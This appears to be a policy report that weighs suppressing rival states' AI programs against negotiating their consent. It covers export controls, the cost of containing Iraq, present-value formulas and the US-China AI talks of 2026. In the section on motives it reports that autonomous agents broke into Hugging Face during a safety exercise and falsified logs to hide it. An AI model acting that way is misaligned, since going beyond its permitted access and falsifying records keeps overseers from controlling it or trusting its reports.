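# The cost of suppressing rival AI programs compared with the cost of securing their consent

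## The two policies and the situation in which they arise

A state that is far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI) has two ways to keep other states from building systems as capable as its own. It can stop them itself, through trade restrictions, spying, sabotage or force. Or it can negotiate an agreement in which they hold back in return for something they want. Governments have used both methods against the spread of nuclear weapons, and writers on AI policy now discuss both for AI. The two methods differ in what they cost, when those costs fall, and what happens once the leading state stops bearing them.

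The AI systems at issue would outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and several American companies say they are trying to build them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its adversaries, calls such systems "powerful AI". Other writers call them artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, if they perform at a particularly high level, superintelligence.

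### A hypothetical case

Suppose one state has the most capable AI in the world and its closest competitor is about two years behind. The leading state's intelligence analysts find a data centre under construction in the competitor's interior. They conclude from the power lines and shipping records that it will hold several hundred thousand specialised chips, enough to train a system comparable to the leader's within eighteen months. The competitor has attacked nobody, and it has broken no treaty, since no treaty on the matter exists.

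The *leading state* is the one that is ahead in AI and whose choice this report examines. A *rival program* is another state's attempt, public or private, to build advanced AI, which the leading state wants to prevent. In the United States, companies seem to have the strongest motive and ability to build powerful AI, but a foreign government may not care whether a program is private or state-run. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

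*Suppression* is preventing a rival program without its government's agreement. The leading state in the example has four instruments for it:

- **Denying inputs.** It can keep chips, chipmaking machines, engineers and rented computing time out of the competitor's reach. The main target is *compute*, the computing power that developers need to train or run AI, which engineers often count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.
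- **Surveillance.** It can watch the site by satellite, intercept messages and recruit informants. Watching stops nothing by itself, but every other instrument depends on knowing where the program is and how far it has got.
- **Sabotage.** It can damage the program covertly, for instance by corrupting the training software or slipping faulty parts into the cooling system, so that the competitor may take the damage for bad luck.
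- **Strikes.** It can openly destroy the data centre, the power station that feeds it or the factory that makes its chips.

A strike here would be a *preventive attack*, one a state makes to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Strategists distinguish this from pre-emption, in which a state strikes a rival that is about to attack. In the example, no attack is coming, and the leading state would be starting a conflict over what the competitor might be able to do in eighteen months.

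The other policy is *negotiated nonproliferation*, an agreement under which states forgo or limit advanced AI in return for benefits, assurances or limits on others. For the data centre, the limits might be a ceiling on the compute that the competitor puts into any one system, perhaps with a matching ceiling for the leading state. The benefits could be money, chips for permitted uses or access to the leading state's own AI. The assurances would be promises by the leading state not to use its superiority in certain ways. *Verification* means checking that a state keeps the agreement, with that state's cooperation. Inspectors might count the chips and read the logs of what ran on them.

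Suppression and agreement both require *enforcement*, the expensive work of detecting forbidden programs and stopping or punishing them. A leading state that signs a treaty still has to look for undeclared data centres, though it has inspectors to help and can hope that there are fewer to find.

Assurances face what bargaining theorists call a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. In Patell and Guest's example, the United States wants to dissuade adversaries from attacking it before it acquires powerful AI, so it promises not to threaten their survival afterwards. But a penalty that would hold the country to its promise today might seem trivial once AI had made it vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders will also be replaced, and those who stay may change their aims. A competitor that gave up its data centre in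 exchange for a promise would have the same two reasons for doubt, and it would have less to fall back on if the promise were broken.

Economists use *present value* to compare payments that a state makes every year with a bargain that it strikes once. The present value of a stream of future costs is the sum today that equals them, with later costs counted for less.

### Acquiescence, consent and compliance

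If work at the data centre stopped, the leading state would be in a different position in each of the following cases, even though a satellite photograph would show the same idle cranes in all of them.

The competitor's government may have halted construction because bombers arrived at a base near its border, without being offered anything in return. It has *acquiesced*, which means only that it does not resist the arrangement, whether from fear, payment or conviction. If the bombers leave, or if its engineers learn to build underground, it will no longer have that reason to stop.

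The leading state may instead have offered the competitor reactors for the electricity grid and early access to its own AI for medicine and industry, and the competitor accepted, though it could have declined and gone on building. This is *consent*, meaning acquiescence in return for terms that the competitor could have refused.

Or the competitor may have signed that same agreement, connected the reactors and moved the chips into a tunnel. It consented but is not *complying*, meaning it is not doing what it agreed to do.

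A government can therefore consent without complying, or comply without consenting, as the frightened government does. A leading state that cares only whether rival systems get built wants compliance, so consent is worth paying for to the extent that it makes compliance cheaper to obtain, easier to check or longer lasting. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and much of the comparison between the two policies depends on the answer.

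An agreement that a state signs under threat is hard to classify. Suppose the leading state offers a competitor reactors and early access, and threatens to bomb its data centre if it refuses. The competitor can negotiate the terms, and it gets something real. It can also refuse, but only in the sense that a robbery victim can, and the agreement is a poor example of consent because the leading state itself made refusal ruinous. One reasonable test is whether the agreement leaves the competitor better off than it would have been if the leading state had left it alone. If the reactors are worth more to it than the data centre was, the threat was unnecessary and the agreement looks like consent. If the agreement is better than being bombed but worse than being left alone, the competitor seems to have signed out of fear.

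Many threats are milder than bombing. A state might threaten to stop selling chips that it may have had no duty to supply, and people disagree about whether that is coercion or ordinary bargaining. Under the Vienna Convention of 1969, the test is force, and a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. A state with overwhelming power may not need to make a threat, because the weaker party can work out for itself what might happen if it refuses.

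A leading state that uses threats to get a rival to sign an agreement has to keep those threats believable for as long as it wants the agreement to hold. It therefore pays for the military forces behind the threat as well as any benefits it offered, and the rival still has a strong reason to leave when it can.

### A lead and a decisive strategic advantage

Having a *lead* in AI means having more capable systems than anyone else at a given moment. A lead can be a matter of months and can disappear. A *decisive strategic advantage* requires far more. Patell and Guest, who take the definition from earlier work, say a state has one when it can get the results it wants "across all levers of power" and can hold that position indefinitely. However good its AI, a state does not have such an advantage if its rivals can still do it unacceptable harm with nuclear weapons, or if it expects them to catch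 up in ten years. There is serious doubt about whether any AI could give a state this advantage.

AI may speed up the development of further AI, so that a small initial lead compounds. But *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a cost that compares well with other means, and that this might sometimes prove unworkable. The study divides the contest between the United States and China into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is close to achieving it, only one has it, and both have it. It adds that the phases may blur if nobody can observe when AGI arrives. The analysts in the hypothetical case above know how far ahead their own state is and how long the competitor will need, but a real government would have to guess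 at both when choosing between suppression and agreement.

A rival's expectations also matter. If it fears that the leading state will gain a decisive advantage, it may act first, even if such an advantage is technically impossible. Patell and Guest report wide disagreement about how likely such a preventive war is. Among the authors they cite, Hendrycks and colleagues give the highest probability and Burdette and colleagues the lowest.

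### Why a state might want to prevent rival programs

The most obvious motive is military. A competitor with powerful AI might design new weapons, mount devastating cyber-attacks or run influence operations better than anyone can run today. A government with this worry may accept a competitor having capable AI if someone can verify that the competitor keeps it out of its armed forces.

Accidents are another motive, and there is now real evidence of the risk. In 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described to VOA another possible accident, in which an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down a hospital by mistake.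 Such an attack could harm a country that had no part in building the system.

Loss of control is the extreme case, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. CNAS lists large-scale loss of control, along with new military capabilities, among five ways AGI could alter the balance of power. Fear of losing control is hard to reconcile with a policy of stopping only rival programs. The Hugging Face agents were American. If the danger lies in the technology, the leading state's own program is as likely to cause the disaster as a rival's, and an agreement to prevent it would have to bind the leading state too.

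### Where things stood at the end of 2026

The United States had a lead over China but not a decisive strategic advantage. VOA reported the view of Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A government that expects to catch up has little reason to give up competing in return for concessions. It is less clear how much China wants AGI in particular. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but has not become the organising aim that it is in Silicon Valley.

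Washington regularly used one instrument of suppression, restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. The two governments described this policy very differently. China's Commerce Ministry called the latest rules an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times, *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). In the same week Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" and was open to making "a deal of some kind" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). Sabotage and strikes remained a subject for planners. CNAS recommends that Washington run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to halt a Chinese AGI effort.

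As a step toward agreement, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said then that a particular aim was to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials held the first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two leaders confirmed the arrangement later that month at a summit in Washington.

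The summit produced a standing dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel through which each government could tell the other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which nearly match. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and promised the next exchange "by November 2026"; the Chinese text used the word AI and said "in November 2026". Neither text defined an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

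None of this was a nonproliferation agreement, because neither side accepted a limit on what it may build. There was therefore nothing to verify and no concession to compensate. An incident channel can reduce the chance that one government mistakes the other's accident for an attack, which is useful when both intend to continue building.

Expectations for the next round were modest. In a 10 November speech reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

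Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of their talks promised greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent reported the one substantive result, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how it would work. The agreement resembles the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, that humans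 would keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, and both cover the use of AI but not its development.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th and were preparing for it through the trade-talks channels. There appears to be no published account of the session or its results. McGuire had already suggested that the results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could allow. At Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, a phrase that would cover most of what a nonproliferation agreement has to contain.

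## How to weigh a recurring cost against a bargain

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why two governments ever fight if they can foresee roughly how a war would end, since they could agree to that outcome beforehand and avoid the deaths and the expense. Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls this the "inefficiency puzzle" of war. Sanctions, patrols and sabotage raise the same puzzle because they also use up resources.

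Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each state 10. The stronger state can expect 60 from a war (70 less 10) and the weaker state 20 (30 less 10). Any division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than fighting. The width of that range, 20, equals the combined cost of the war.

Fearon argued that private information or a commitment problem can keep governments from reaching a deal in that range. When information is private, one side may bluff about its strength or resolve, and the other may risk war to call the bluff. A rival AI program makes the commitment problem acute, because a competitor with a half-built data centre will be much stronger in eighteen months, and the leading state has to decide now how far it can trust the competitor to keep today's promises then.

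### When peace costs more than war

In most models in this tradition, the two sides either fight or bargain, and a peaceful bargain costs nothing. Coe argues that peace is often expensive, because states arm against each other, outsiders impose sanctions on them, or one side extracts tribute and so discourages the other from producing anything worth taking.

In the example above, suppose that keeping the peace costs the two states 25 between them, in garrisons, patrols and lost trade. Only 75 is left to divide, while they expect 80 together from a war. No division of 75 can give one side 60 and the other 20, so they fight, even if neither is bluffing and neither expects the balance of power to shift. Holding an adversary down can therefore cost more than going to war with it. Coe concludes that such a war may leave both sides better off than peace would have, and that outsiders who prevent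 it may do harm.

The comparison is with an armed and expensive peace, however. A settlement without war or containment would be better for both sides than either, which brings Fearon's puzzle back. Coe answers it with a model of the United States and Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. In each round the United States decides whether to contain Iraq, and then whether to attack or offer a settlement. Iraq accepts the offer or fights, and if it accepts, it chooses whether to seek nuclear weapons anyway. Three features of the model together produce the waste, and removing any one of them would end it:

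- Iraq cannot commit itself to forgoing the advantages of nuclear weapons once it has them.
- Without containment, it cannot commit itself to not seeking them.
- The United States cannot watch Iraq perfectly and at no cost, or react instantly to what it sees.

Let λ be the chance that a secret weapons program succeeds in a given period, and σ the chance that the other side detects it. In the model, a state cheats on a deal if λ times its gain from the weapons exceeds (1 − λ)σ times its loss from getting caught. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose λ is 10%. If σ is 50%, cheating pays only when the gain is more than 4.5 times the loss. If σ is 10%, the gain need only exceed 0.9 times the loss. Coe thinks σ was very low for Iraq. The country had come close to a bomb before 1991 without foreign intelligence agencies or international inspectors noticing, and inspectors later missed major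 parts of its weapons programs until the programs' director defected.

He therefore assumes that Iraq would have cheated on any deal that came without containment. The United States must then choose between containment and war, and under his assumptions it goes to war exactly when containment costs more. This result depends heavily on ruling out a deal. Better monitoring, or benefits that a state would be very reluctant to lose, would make a deal an option again. But monitoring can also endanger the inspected state. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman identify this as the main obstacle to arms control, since inspectors must see enough to be sure of compliance without learning so much that they threaten the state's security. Vanderbilt University's page *Andrew Coe* lists a related article, *Containing Rogues: A Theory of Asymmetric Arming* (2018).

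### The present value of suppression

Four quantities determine the present value of suppression:

- c is the cost in the first year.
- g is the rate at which the yearly cost grows.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the government marks down future costs, usually because money it does not spend now can earn interest or reduce its debt.
- h is the chance, each year, that the need for suppression ends. The rival government might fall or lose interest, or defences might make its program harmless. Statisticians call such a yearly chance a hazard rate.

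The first year costs c. Seen from today, the second year costs c × (1 + g)(1 − h)/(1 + r): more because the price has risen, less because the state may no longer need the policy, and less again because the payment lies a year off. Each further year multiplies the figure by the same factor. A series of this kind adds up to its first term divided by one minus the factor, and for small rates the total comes very close to

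**S = c / (r + h − g)**

With c at 100, r at 2%, h at 3% and no growth, S is 2,000, or twenty times the first year's cost. Growth of 2% a year raises S to 3,333, and growth of 4% raises it to 10,000.

When g reaches r + h, the sum has no limit. At 5% growth in this example, the rise in the bill exactly offsets the discount and the chance that the need ends, so every year adds another 100 in today's money. The total is 2,000 after twenty years and 5,000 after fifty. Above 5%, each year adds more than the one before. In practice, a government will run out of money or decide that the rival program would do less harm than the effort to stop it. An unlimited S therefore means that the government cannot keep up suppression forever, so it should ask when the policy will end and what the rival will do then.

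Dictatorships fall, but people seldom forget how to build something, so h, the chance that the need ends, may be close to zero if the rival AI program rests on knowledge that will not disappear. In the example, S is then 5,000 if costs do not grow, and unlimited if they grow by 2% a year. Costs could well grow at that rate if training becomes cheaper and more actors can afford it.

### What it cost to contain Iraq

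After driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the United States and its allies spent twelve years containing Iraq. They restricted its trade, demanded that it disarm and admit weapons inspectors, barred its aircraft from flying over its own north and south, and stopped ships at sea to enforce the sanctions. One of their main aims was to prevent Iraq from trying again to build a nuclear weapon. It had come close by 1991, even though Israel had bombed one of its reactors ten years earlier.

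*War in Iraq versus Containment* (Davis, Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimates what containing Iraq cost the United States. The economists circulated a first version shortly before the invasion of March 2003, and the revision relies largely on what could have been known then. They found that containment occupied about 28,000 American troops, 30 ships and 200 aircraft before the build-up to the war.

They estimated the cost of these forces in two ways. The first adds $6.4 billion a year for the troops, $4.7 billion for the wear, upkeep and financing of equipment, and $0.2 billion for munitions, which comes to about $11.3 billion. The second takes a tenth of the full cost of running a 300-ship navy and scales it up to cover the other services, which gives $17.8 billion. They saw no strong reason to prefer either method, so they took the average, $14.5 billion a year in 2003 prices, or about 4%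 of the American defence budget.

These figures are much higher than a budget office would have reported. Official estimates of a military operation usually include only spending beyond the routine, so they leave out soldiers' basic pay and the wear on ships the navy already owns. This method implies that moving troops from one commitment to another costs almost nothing, which is true only if they were doing nothing useful before. When Davis and colleagues added the missing items to the Congressional Budget Office's projections for the combat phase of an Iraq war, the totals rose by 56% to 67%. Counting only supplementary spending would also underestimate the cost of suppressing an AI program, since existing intelligence agencies and armed forces would do much of the work.

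They converted the yearly cost to a present value using a discount rate of 2%, the inflation-adjusted yield on ten-year American government bonds in early 2003. They assumed that the cost would stay constant and that each year there was a 3% chance, the hazard rate, that the regime would peacefully give way to a harmless one. The short formula divides $14.54 billion by 0.05, the sum of the two rates, to give $291 billion. The exact year-by-year sum gives their figure of $297 billion.

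The 3% hazard rate is a judgement, as Davis and colleagues knew of no statistical study of how long such regimes last. They called the rate optimistic, although it implies another 33 years of hostile rule on average. They supported it by noting that the Soviet Union lasted 69 years and that the United States had already kept large forces in Korea for more than 50. A rate of 2% raises the total to $371 billion, and a rate of 5% lowers it to $212 billion. The yearly cost is also uncertain. The total is $198 billion if a third of the forces would have been in the region anyway, and $395 billion if effective containment needed a third more of them.

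Containment also brought crises. When Iraqi troops massed near Kuwait in October 1994, the United States raised its forces in the region to about 60,000 and sent another 350 aircraft. In December 1998 the United States and Britain struck Iraq with aircraft and missiles for four days to punish it for obstructing inspectors. The inspectors did not return until November 2002, when an invasion seemed imminent. Davis and colleagues therefore added four contingencies to their basic cost estimate: costly threats, limited wars, a later full-scale war and a terrorist attack that the regime might assist. These raised the present value of containment's cost to $346 billion in their optimistic scenario, $441 billion in the middle one and $705 billion in the pessimistic one.

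Much of the highest figure comes from an assumed risk of terrorism. The pessimistic scenario assumes that the survival of the Iraqi regime raises the annual chance of a $250 billion attack on the United States by five percentage points. That adds $12.5 billion to the expected annual cost, nearly as much as all the ships, aircraft and troops. People disputed the link between Iraq and such attacks at the time, and some expected an invasion to make attacks more likely. The lower part of the range, roughly $350 to $440 billion, rests on less speculative assumptions.

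Davis and colleagues estimated that the war would cost between $106 billion and $872 billion, depending on the scenario. By January 2006 they expected the actual war to cost $410 to $630 billion, and they concluded that it was hard to tell whether war or containment cost more. In their basic case, containment is clearly cheaper than the actual war, and the two become comparable only when contingencies are included. In their most expensive war scenario, the occupation fails, a dangerous new regime emerges, and the United States returns to containment in 2014. A state that goes to war to escape a recurring cost may therefore end up paying for both the war and containment.

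Coe points out that Davis and colleagues' calculation leaves out growth in the yearly cost of containment. He argues that nearly every part of that cost was rising by 2002. Under the United Nations' Oil-for-Food programme, Iraq could choose who bought its oil, and it used the contracts to win over France, Russia and China. Its neighbours meanwhile profited from illegal trade. To restore the sanctions, the United States would have had to compensate the neighbours and do most of the enforcing itself. If the yearly cost had grown by 2% a year, the present value of containment would have been about $485 billion instead of $297 billion, which is more than the $414 billion that Davis and colleagues calculated for a five-year occupation. However, Coe does not measure the growth, and his list of rising costs relies heavily, as he acknowledges, on a book by Kenneth Pollack that argued for the invasion.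 He also thinks the timing of the war depended on the change in American public opinion after the attacks of 11 September 2001, not on cost alone.

Davis and colleagues acknowledge much of what they omit. They count only American costs, leaving out Britain's. They do not consider the war's effects on oil prices, on other governments that might want nuclear weapons, or on the standing of the United States. They also do not ask whether a redesigned containment policy could have done less harm to Iraqis. They compare containment only with war, so their calculation cannot show whether a negotiated settlement would have cost less than either.

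After invading Iraq, the Americans found no large stockpiles of forbidden weapons. According to Coe, Iraq had temporarily given them up in the hope of getting the sanctions lifted. Part of the need for containment had ended years earlier, but the United States kept paying for it because it did not know this. In practice, then, h is the chance that the danger ends and the leading state finds out. Inspectors who can establish that a program has stopped are valuable even when they catch nobody, because they let the leading state stop paying.

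### The cost of an agreement that may collapse

An agreement costs K at the start, which might pay for reactors, chips or debt relief, and then m each year for continuing benefits and inspections. Each year it has a chance q of collapsing, which would force the leading state to turn to suppression after all. The present value of the cost of suppression at that point, S′, may well exceed S, because the rival will have had time to learn, hide equipment or spend the benefits on its program.

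The earlier formula needs little change. The yearly payment m now stops for two reasons, because the need ends or because the agreement collapses, so h + q takes the place of h and the payments are worth m/(r + h + q). The expected cost of collapse is qS′ for each year that the agreement is still running, and it shrinks at the same rate. Adding the initial price gives

**A = K + (m + qS′) / (r + h + q)**

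These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates about AI. Suppose c is 100, r + h is 5% and g is zero, so suppression costs 2,000. Suppose also that the agreement costs 100 at signing and 30 a year, and that suppression after a collapse costs 2,500.

| Yearly chance of collapse (q) | Cost of the agreement (A) | Saving compared with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 700 | 1,300 |
| 2% | 1,243 | 757 |
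| 5% | 1,650 | 350 |
| 10% | 1,967 | 33 |
| 20% | 2,220 | −220 |

The agreement is cheaper as long as q, its annual chance of collapse, stays below about 11%. While it lasts, the leading state pays 30 a year instead of 100, which saves 70, minus 5 for tying up the initial 100. If it collapses, the state loses the initial 100, and suppression costs 500 more than it would have at the outset. The break-even chance is therefore 65 divided by 600, or 10.8% a year. An agreement with that chance of collapse lasts about nine years on average, so a bargain can be worth making even if nobody expects it to be permanent.

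The break-even chance of collapse depends heavily on S′. If suppression costs the same after a collapse as before, the break-even rises to 65% a year, and almost any agreement is worth trying. If suppression after a collapse costs 4,000, the break-even drops to about 3%. A rival might also use the agreement as cover and finish its system before anyone noticed. S′ would then have to include the expected harm from that system, and if that raised S′ to 20,000, the agreement would be worth signing only if the yearly chance of collapse were below 0.4%.

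Suppression can also fail, and a fair comparison includes the cost of failure under both policies. So far the example has assumed that suppression always works as long as the state pays for it. If it instead has a 1% chance each year of letting a rival system through, at a cost of 20,000, the present value of its cost rises from 2,000 to 5,000. The comparison then depends mainly on which policy is more likely to miss a hidden program, and much less on the price of either.

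If suppression becomes 2% more expensive every year, a lasting agreement saves far more than it would if costs stayed constant, but a late collapse leaves the state with higher costs. Assuming that a collapse always makes suppression a quarter more expensive than it would otherwise have been at that date, the break-even falls from 11% to just under 8%. An agreement that only postpones suppression is a weak answer to rising costs, unless it also slows the rise.

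The leading state can influence q through the terms it offers. Suppose the agreement has a 5% chance of collapse, and raising the yearly payment from 30 to 40 would reduce that to 3%. The total cost would fall from 1,650 to about 1,540, even though the leading state would pay a third more each year. In this model, consent has financial value because a rival with more to lose by leaving is less likely to leave. If more generous terms do not change the rival's behaviour, they only add to the cost.

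How much the rival would want in return depends partly on how much it loses under suppression. Davis and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that Iraq lost about $150 billion in oil revenue between 1991 and 2002, or $12.5 billion a year. That is nearly as much as the United States was spending on containment. The estimate overstates the waste, since the unsold oil was still in the ground, but both governments were losing a lot of money, and a workable settlement would have had large savings to divide.

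### Costs that resist pricing

A formula's result can be no more accurate than the estimates a government puts into it. Coe reports that the economist Alan Krueger dismissed such estimates for Iraq as "little more than educated guessing by other means". Three kinds of cost are especially hard to estimate.

Suppression carries a small risk of escalating into a very costly war. If the chance of a war costing 50,000 is 0.1% each year, the expected cost is 50 a year, and the total cost in the example rises from 2,000 to 3,000. If the chance is 0.01%, the total rises only to 2,100. No intelligence service can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, and there are far too few historical cases to help.

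The money value assigned to a death may determine the result of the comparison. Davis and colleagues charged $6.9 million for each American soldier killed, but counted Iraqi deaths separately and put no money value on them. They estimated that under containment 10,000 to 30,000 Iraqis would have gone on dying prematurely each year, deaths they blamed largely on the regime. At $6.9 million each, even 10,000 deaths a year would come to $69 billion, nearly five times the entire military bill. They judged that a war would probably kill fewer Iraqis than continued containment, but warned that an extended civil war could reverse this, and sectarian conflict did follow the invasion. The targeted government could have prevented many of the deaths under sanctions, so whether to count them as a cost of suppression at all is a moral question.

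Legitimacy has no market price either, but losing it costs money later. Coe writes that as Iraqis grew poorer, many people blamed the sanctions and their main defender, the United States. Governments became less willing to enforce the sanctions, and Washington had to spend more effort and political capital to hold the coalition together. Damage to a reputation can thus raise g later. An agreement can also lose legitimacy if people come to see it as a reward for threatening behaviour or as imposed on a weaker state.

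A government can still use the comparison without pricing these things. It can calculate the difference between the two policies' known costs, then ask how large the unpriced costs would have to be to reverse it. In the example with a 5% chance of collapse, the agreement is cheaper by 350, so a government that still prefers suppression must believe that the agreement's unpriced costs exceed those of suppression by at least that much.

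## Export controls and sanctions

Denying AI programs the inputs they need is the only form of suppression that any state now practises at scale against them. In October 2022 the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A year later it extended the rules to chips that the American designer Nvidia had built to fall just under the first limits. In April 2025 it required a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the rules, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences. In December it announced that it would allow sales of the more powerful H200. HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules* cites congressional data showing that the government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May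 2026. The controls therefore only limit China's access to computing power.

### How denial slows a program

An AI chip consists mainly of a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies it with data. The research institute Epoch AI examines how the controls affect both parts in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026).

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, can make up part of the difference by using larger dies or putting more dies in each package. But a larger die is more likely to contain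 a defect, so each silicon wafer yields fewer usable dies.

Memory is an even tighter limit. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* explains that the controls also keep advanced lithography machines from CXMT, China's main memory maker. Huawei cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the chips it wants to build.

The result is fewer and weaker chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. It compares their computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips, first shipped in 2022, that would match it on paper. By this measure, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute. Developers short of compute have to train smaller systems, test fewer ideas or serve fewer users.

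Within months, a ban on finished chips affects what a developer can buy. A ban on chipmaking tools can take several years to affect AI systems, because it first constrains factories and then the supply of chips. Its effects should also last longer, because importing a chip is much easier than learning to build a lithography machine. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030.

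### How China has adapted

Huawei stockpiled foreign components, and its best chip of 2025 contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could have enough stored and smuggled memory for about 430,000 chips in 2026, after which the stockpile will be gone.

Other buyers turned to smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the scale of this smuggling in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were on their way to China by the end of 2025. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Many of these allegations remain unproven, but most smuggling probably never comes to light, and Epoch AI assumes that about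 a quarter of it does. The second method multiplies the number of dealers on the Chinese black market by the volume each appears to sell. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and combining them gives 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The middle figure would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and three-quarters of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied most of China's compute. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) summarises an earlier study by Grunewald and Fist, which estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. Customs records offer a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia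 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling makes the policy less worthwhile for the leading state, which gives up sales and annoys the target but denies it only some of the compute.

Chinese companies also rented computing power in foreign data centres. This was generally legal until November 2026, and the smuggling estimates leave it out because no chip enters China.

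The slowest response is to build a domestic industry. Huawei has designed its products around its shortages. One version of its 2026 chip probably uses slower memory that CXMT can make in quantity. Huawei intends that version for reading prompts, when memory speed matters less. It also links 384 of its chips into a single system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

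### The agency's budget and the exporters' losses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year. Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027, and for 65 enforcement officers overseas instead of 25. He said the current staff had more cases than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". Torres (2026), *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the request for the whole bureau at $450 million, up from $235 million.

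Even the larger sum is about a thirtieth of the $14.5 billion a year that Davis and colleagues estimated for containing Iraq, before adjusting for inflation. The sum leaves out the costs to intelligence agencies of finding smugglers and to companies of checking their customers, but includes work on goods unrelated to AI. BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, more than twice the enforcement unit's 2026 budget, but a penalty on an American firm only moves money within the country.

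The bureau wants to do more enforcement, so the proposed 147% increase does not mean that the same work has become that much more expensive. Its funded positions grew more slowly between 2013 and 2024, from 403 to 585, or a little over 3% a year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Part of the recent money went to enforcing controls on Russia.

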